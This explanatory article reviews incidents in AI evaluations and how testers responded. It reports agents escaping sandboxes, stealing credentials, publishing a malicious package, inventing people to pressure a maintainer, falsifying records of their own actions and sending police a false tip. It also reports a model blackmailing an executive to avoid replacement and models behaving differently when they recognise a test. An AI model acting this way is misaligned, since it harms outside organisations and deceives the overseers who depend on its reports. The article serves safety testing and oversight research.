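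The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, had six days on OpenAI's premises and more than a thousand transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, and their investigation did not cover its planned remedies. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified some of the record of their own actions. Angulo and colleagues sensibly conclude that testers need to monitor the boundary of a sandbox separately, because a system that has broken out may also have altered the transcript.

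Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs, which the company began after OpenAI's disclosure. In six of the runs, Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the tests' supplier had left them connected. In the most serious case, the models extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

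Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them in late July, up to three months after the event, which would be very late for a debriefing. Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, that the company's first search missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found nothing else as serious, though the reliability of this result depends on how well a Claude model recognises misconduct by other Claude models.

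At AISI, seven models attempted two cyber ranges in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs between 25 and 28 July. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that several attempts nearly succeeded and that human vigilance stopped them rather than any technical barrier. In some runs, faulty instructions had led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but other agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

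Later disclosures went beyond cybersecurity tests. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, or worked around data access restrictions. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that in one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The police system classified the tip as spam, and it never reached the investigation. The model's instructions prohibited several sensitive actions but did not mention submitting forms.

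All three organisations have since changed how they test.

| Tester | Internet access | Monitoring | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More isolated sandboxes and tighter limits on access | Automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning in all tests where its stronger models use tools | Training that rewards models for stopping when a task is broken or impossible |
| Anthropic | No live web access in internal tests since October, until the company has confirmed that its controls work | More continuous monitoring of transcripts | Closer checks on outside suppliers of tests |
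| AISI | Testers must justify access each time | Monitoring during a run that can block actions | Checks that each task has a permitted solution |

### Stopping in time

A stopping rule needs someone who sees the warning and has the authority to act on it. One team at OpenAI had noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related fault on 5 July did not know how significant this was. They repaired the fault and restarted the tests. AISI isolated the affected machines within an hour of its first alert, but the activity had already gone on for about three days.

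OpenAI now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it learned from this incident. A different kind of misconduct might take longer to detect.

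In a drug trial, an independent board often reviews serious side effects because the company running the trial has an interest in continuing it. AI testing has no regular equivalent. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Wijk and colleagues made a start on this during six days at OpenAI, but the company decided what they could publish.

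### What a small pilot can rule out

AISI's figures show how little a short pilot can reveal. Across all models, 10 of 122 runs were affected, or 8.2%. If each run had the same independent chance of an incident, the probability of ten clean runs would be

(112 ÷ 122)¹⁰ ≈ 0.425

Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, while the other five models had no incidents in 44 runs between them. At the combined rate of 10 incidents in 122 runs, a team that tried ten runs first would have had a 42.5% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

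| Share of runs with an incident | Chance that 10 runs are all clean | Chance that 100 runs are all clean | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.9% (Mythos 5) | 9.6% | Almost zero | 13 |
| 8.2% (all models) | 42.5% | 0.02% | 36 |
| 2.9% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 74.8% | 5.5% | 104 |
| 0.1% (illustrative) | 99.0% | 90.5% | 2,995 |

After *n* runs without an incident, the highest incident rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or approximately 3 ÷ *n*. For 100 runs, this is 2.95%. At that rate, a full evaluation of 10,000 runs would produce about 300 incidents. A 3% chance of mild distress might be acceptable in a questionnaire study, but that rate is much less acceptable when each incident could be a break-in at another company.

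These calculations assume that runs are independent, but in practice they were not. At AISI, one agent left accounts and instructions on a public site, and later agents found and used them. At OpenAI, a single agent started the main message board, and more than 50 others joined within a few hours. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing took part. A pilot that ran ten agents one after another in clean environments could not have shown these interactions, however many times the testers repeated it.

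A small dose of a drug can be safe when a large one is not, so drug developers raise the dose in steps and check for side effects at each one. AI testers could likewise start with a few agents in a sealed environment, then gradually increase the number running at once, the computing power each may use and the websites each may reach. OpenAI found that agents with a very large allowance for reasoning drove its incident, so a pilot with a small allowance would have been misleading. Testers would also have to repeat the steps for each new model, because the good behavior of five models at AISI gave no warning about Mythos 5.

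### Safety against realism

Complete isolation would have protected Hugging Face and the other organisations, but it changes what a test measures. AISI gave its agents internet access because a capable human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. An agent that fails in a sealed range might succeed with a tool that anyone can download, and a government relying on the sealed test would then underestimate the danger.

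Switching off a model's safeguards creates a similar conflict. It shows what the model could do if someone removed or defeated them, but it makes the test less like ordinary use. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test, and found that using the public ChatGPT's instructions and harness could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. If the rate were 5% without them, it would be below 0.05% with them, and testers would need about 6,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one case. Testing without safeguards is therefore an efficient way to find dangerous behaviour, but it gives a poor estimate of how often customers will encounter it.

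Clear rules are an easy way to make tests safer. AISI had not told its agents to avoid targeting real people, and Anthropic thinks Claude probably would not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had stated which systems were in scope. Anthropic's later test Siren, published in November 2026, supports this. It gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with useful but forbidden resources within reach. Stating the rules of the environment reduced attempts to go beyond it. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 misused the forbidden resources in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, while the rates for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models were between 0.6% and 1.6%.

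Warning a model to stay inside its sandbox can reduce its attempts to leave without eliminating them, so instructions can supplement a barrier but not replace it. They also change what the test measures, because a model that stays inside after a warning may not do so without one, and real users will not always give the warning.

It is usually better to test ability and restraint separately. Testers can measure ability in a sealed test environment stocked with the tools and web pages that an attacker would want. They can measure restraint with decoys, as in Siren, where a model that breaks the rules reaches only fake targets. Neither test needs the open internet. For tests that do, such as those of web search agents, a list of permitted sites limits the damage, though even a permitted site may have a form that an agent should not submit.

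### When the model recognises the test

Decoys work only if the model takes them for real, because a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. The equivalent in people is the Hawthorne effect, a change in behaviour under observation. It is named after a factory near Chicago where researchers studied working conditions in the 1920s and 1930s, though later analysts doubted that the original data showed much of an effect.

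Psychologists often wait for participants to get used to an observer. This does not work with a model that starts every run with no memory of earlier ones, and its training data may also have included descriptions of the test. But testers, unlike psychologists, can run the same model thousands of times with small changes to the scenario, read its written reasoning and, if they have access, alter its internal activity.

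Models can often tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group. The models were asked directly, though, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not mention it unprompted. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated test of its behaviour. It may have recognised tests more often than that, because a model can notice something without writing it down. Newer models may differ.

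Models appear to behave differently when they recognise a test. In an Anthropic study from 2025, models worked as email agents at fictional companies and discovered that someone planned to replace them. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. In another, it first considered whether the situation was real. It tried to blackmail the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was a test.

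If a model with these two rates recognised 80% of its tests, it would misbehave in 0.8 × 6.5 + 0.2 × 55.1 = 16.2% of them. If it always took real use for real, it would misbehave there 55.1% of the time, more than three times as often. But these rates do not prove that the belief caused the restraint, because the belief came from the model's own judgement of each scenario. The model might have been more likely to decide that a scenario was a test in runs where it was already inclined to behave well. The experiments on Sonnet 4.5 are better evidence of cause, because Anthropic directly suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, and misbehaviour increased in some cases.

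Results can also improve because a test has become well known. Exame reports that several later Claude models never resorted to blackmail in the original scenario, but that Anthropic warned that earlier knowledge of the test might have influenced this. In this case, data contamination and evaluation awareness overlap. Similarly, the newest models may have low rates in Siren because they respect limits or because they recognise the bait.

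In the cybersecurity incidents, Claude made the opposite mistake and treated real companies as part of a simulation, as its instructions had told it to. Early in one run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its malicious package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' calendars showed 2026. Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real in all four of its runs and continued, while a newer internal model stopped once it recognised this. Anthropic cautions that the scenarios differed and that this was not a controlled comparison. AISI has mixed evidence on whether its agents recognised that they were dealing with real people.

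A model's belief that it is being tested can therefore bias the result in either direction. A model that suspects its honesty is being tested may behave better than usual, while a model that believes it is in a hacking exercise may do things it would otherwise refuse. More realistic simulations reduce the first problem but can make the second more dangerous, because a model that has learned that realistic-looking companies are usually fake has less reason to stop when it encounters a real one.

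Testers can measure part of the effect by randomising the clues. They might run a scenario 500 times with an obviously invented company name and 500 times with a plausible one, both in a sealed environment, and compare the rates of misconduct. If the rates were 5% and 10%, the difference of 5 points would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison covers only the clues the testers thought to vary, and a model may rely on others.
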